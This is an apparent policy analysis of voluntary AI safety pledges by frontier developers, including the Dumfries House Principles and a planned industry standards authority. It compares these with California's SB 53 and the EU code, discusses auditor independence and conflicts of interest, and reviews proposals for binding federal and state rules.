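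The newest commitments are Britain's ten Dumfries House Principles, which several developers signed in December. King Charles had invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone.

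| | Who writes the standard | Who pays the checker | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company, under headings set by law | The state, if it investigates | The public sees frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code | Experts appointed by the EU; the company writes its own framework | The EU funds the AI Office | The AI Office | Large fines under the AI Act |
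| Joint Commitment | The White House and the companies; each company sets its internal standards | The company hires the auditor | A board committee reviews progress | Nothing announced |
| Standards Authority | The planned industry body | Not announced | Not announced | Powers not set out |
| Dumfries House Principles | The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, after talks with companies | No checker announced | Not announced | Unclear |

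### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, auditors for some of the factories were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and knew that some of their readings would be rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

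Several things changed at once in that experiment, so payment alone may not explain the result. But judging whether a model is safe is much less simple than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor will have far more room to be generous.

Dependence can also be less direct. In November a group of critics signed a statement accusing Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a message from one of them, Dan Hendrycks, who wrote that several AI safety groups had privately agreed but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". This is weak evidence, because Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor, and the groups are unnamed. The worry is still plausible because the field is small, and many of the people qualified to check a company have worked for it or would like to. The Future of Life Institute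 now asks companies about their financial ties to the outsiders who test their models.

### Should the industry write its own rules?

The main arguments for industry standards, as for voluntary schemes in other industries, are speed and inside knowledge. A standards body could revise a test in weeks, while Congress is at an impasse. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress.

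The companies can also point out that they reportedly wanted federal oversight for their new authority. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so an industry body may have been the best they could get.

Voluntary work can also prepare the way for a law, as the boiler code did. The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are roughly what California and the EU now require, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing them. But California also copied the voluntary system's main weakness by letting each company choose its own rules.

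The companies modelled their authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokers on behalf of the industry. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and those who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. It is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the AI authority would begin without government oversight, and a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

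Critics fear that pledges will replace laws. Duball calls the joint commitment a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Trump also praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and if he believes they police themselves well, he has little reason to sign a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

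Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. If Congress replaced those laws with a federal one as light as SB 53, California could no longer strengthen its own rules.

So far the pledges have not kept states from acting. Within seven weeks of the joint commitment, California had sued one of the signatories and published proposals for much stricter rules. The critics have a stronger case at the federal level, but Trump opposed legislation before the companies signed anything, so the pledge may be more an excuse for federal inaction than the cause of it.

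### Proposals for binding rules

Some developers now say they want laws. In September, Sam Altman called for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating an AI slowdown with China. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These proposals deserve some credit, since a company that wanted no rules would be unlikely to propose giving the government a veto. But supporting a law that doesn't exist yet commits a company to little. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's reassuring public messages did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It also points out that when developers endorse a pause, they attach so many conditions that none of them has to pause first. A better test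 will be whether they support a particular bill that might delay their own next model.

In November Representative Lori Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum for AI laws and treat AI that improves itself as a new kind of catastrophic risk. Bill Gates has asked Congress for a separate AI regulator.

California's plans are more immediate. A report that Newsom commissioned recommends independent monitors inside AI companies, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to build better AI. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. Monitors would fill the largest gap in SB 53, because an outsider would see how a company makes decisions before an accident. They would need the right to see internal documents, and preferably a salary that the company doesn't control.
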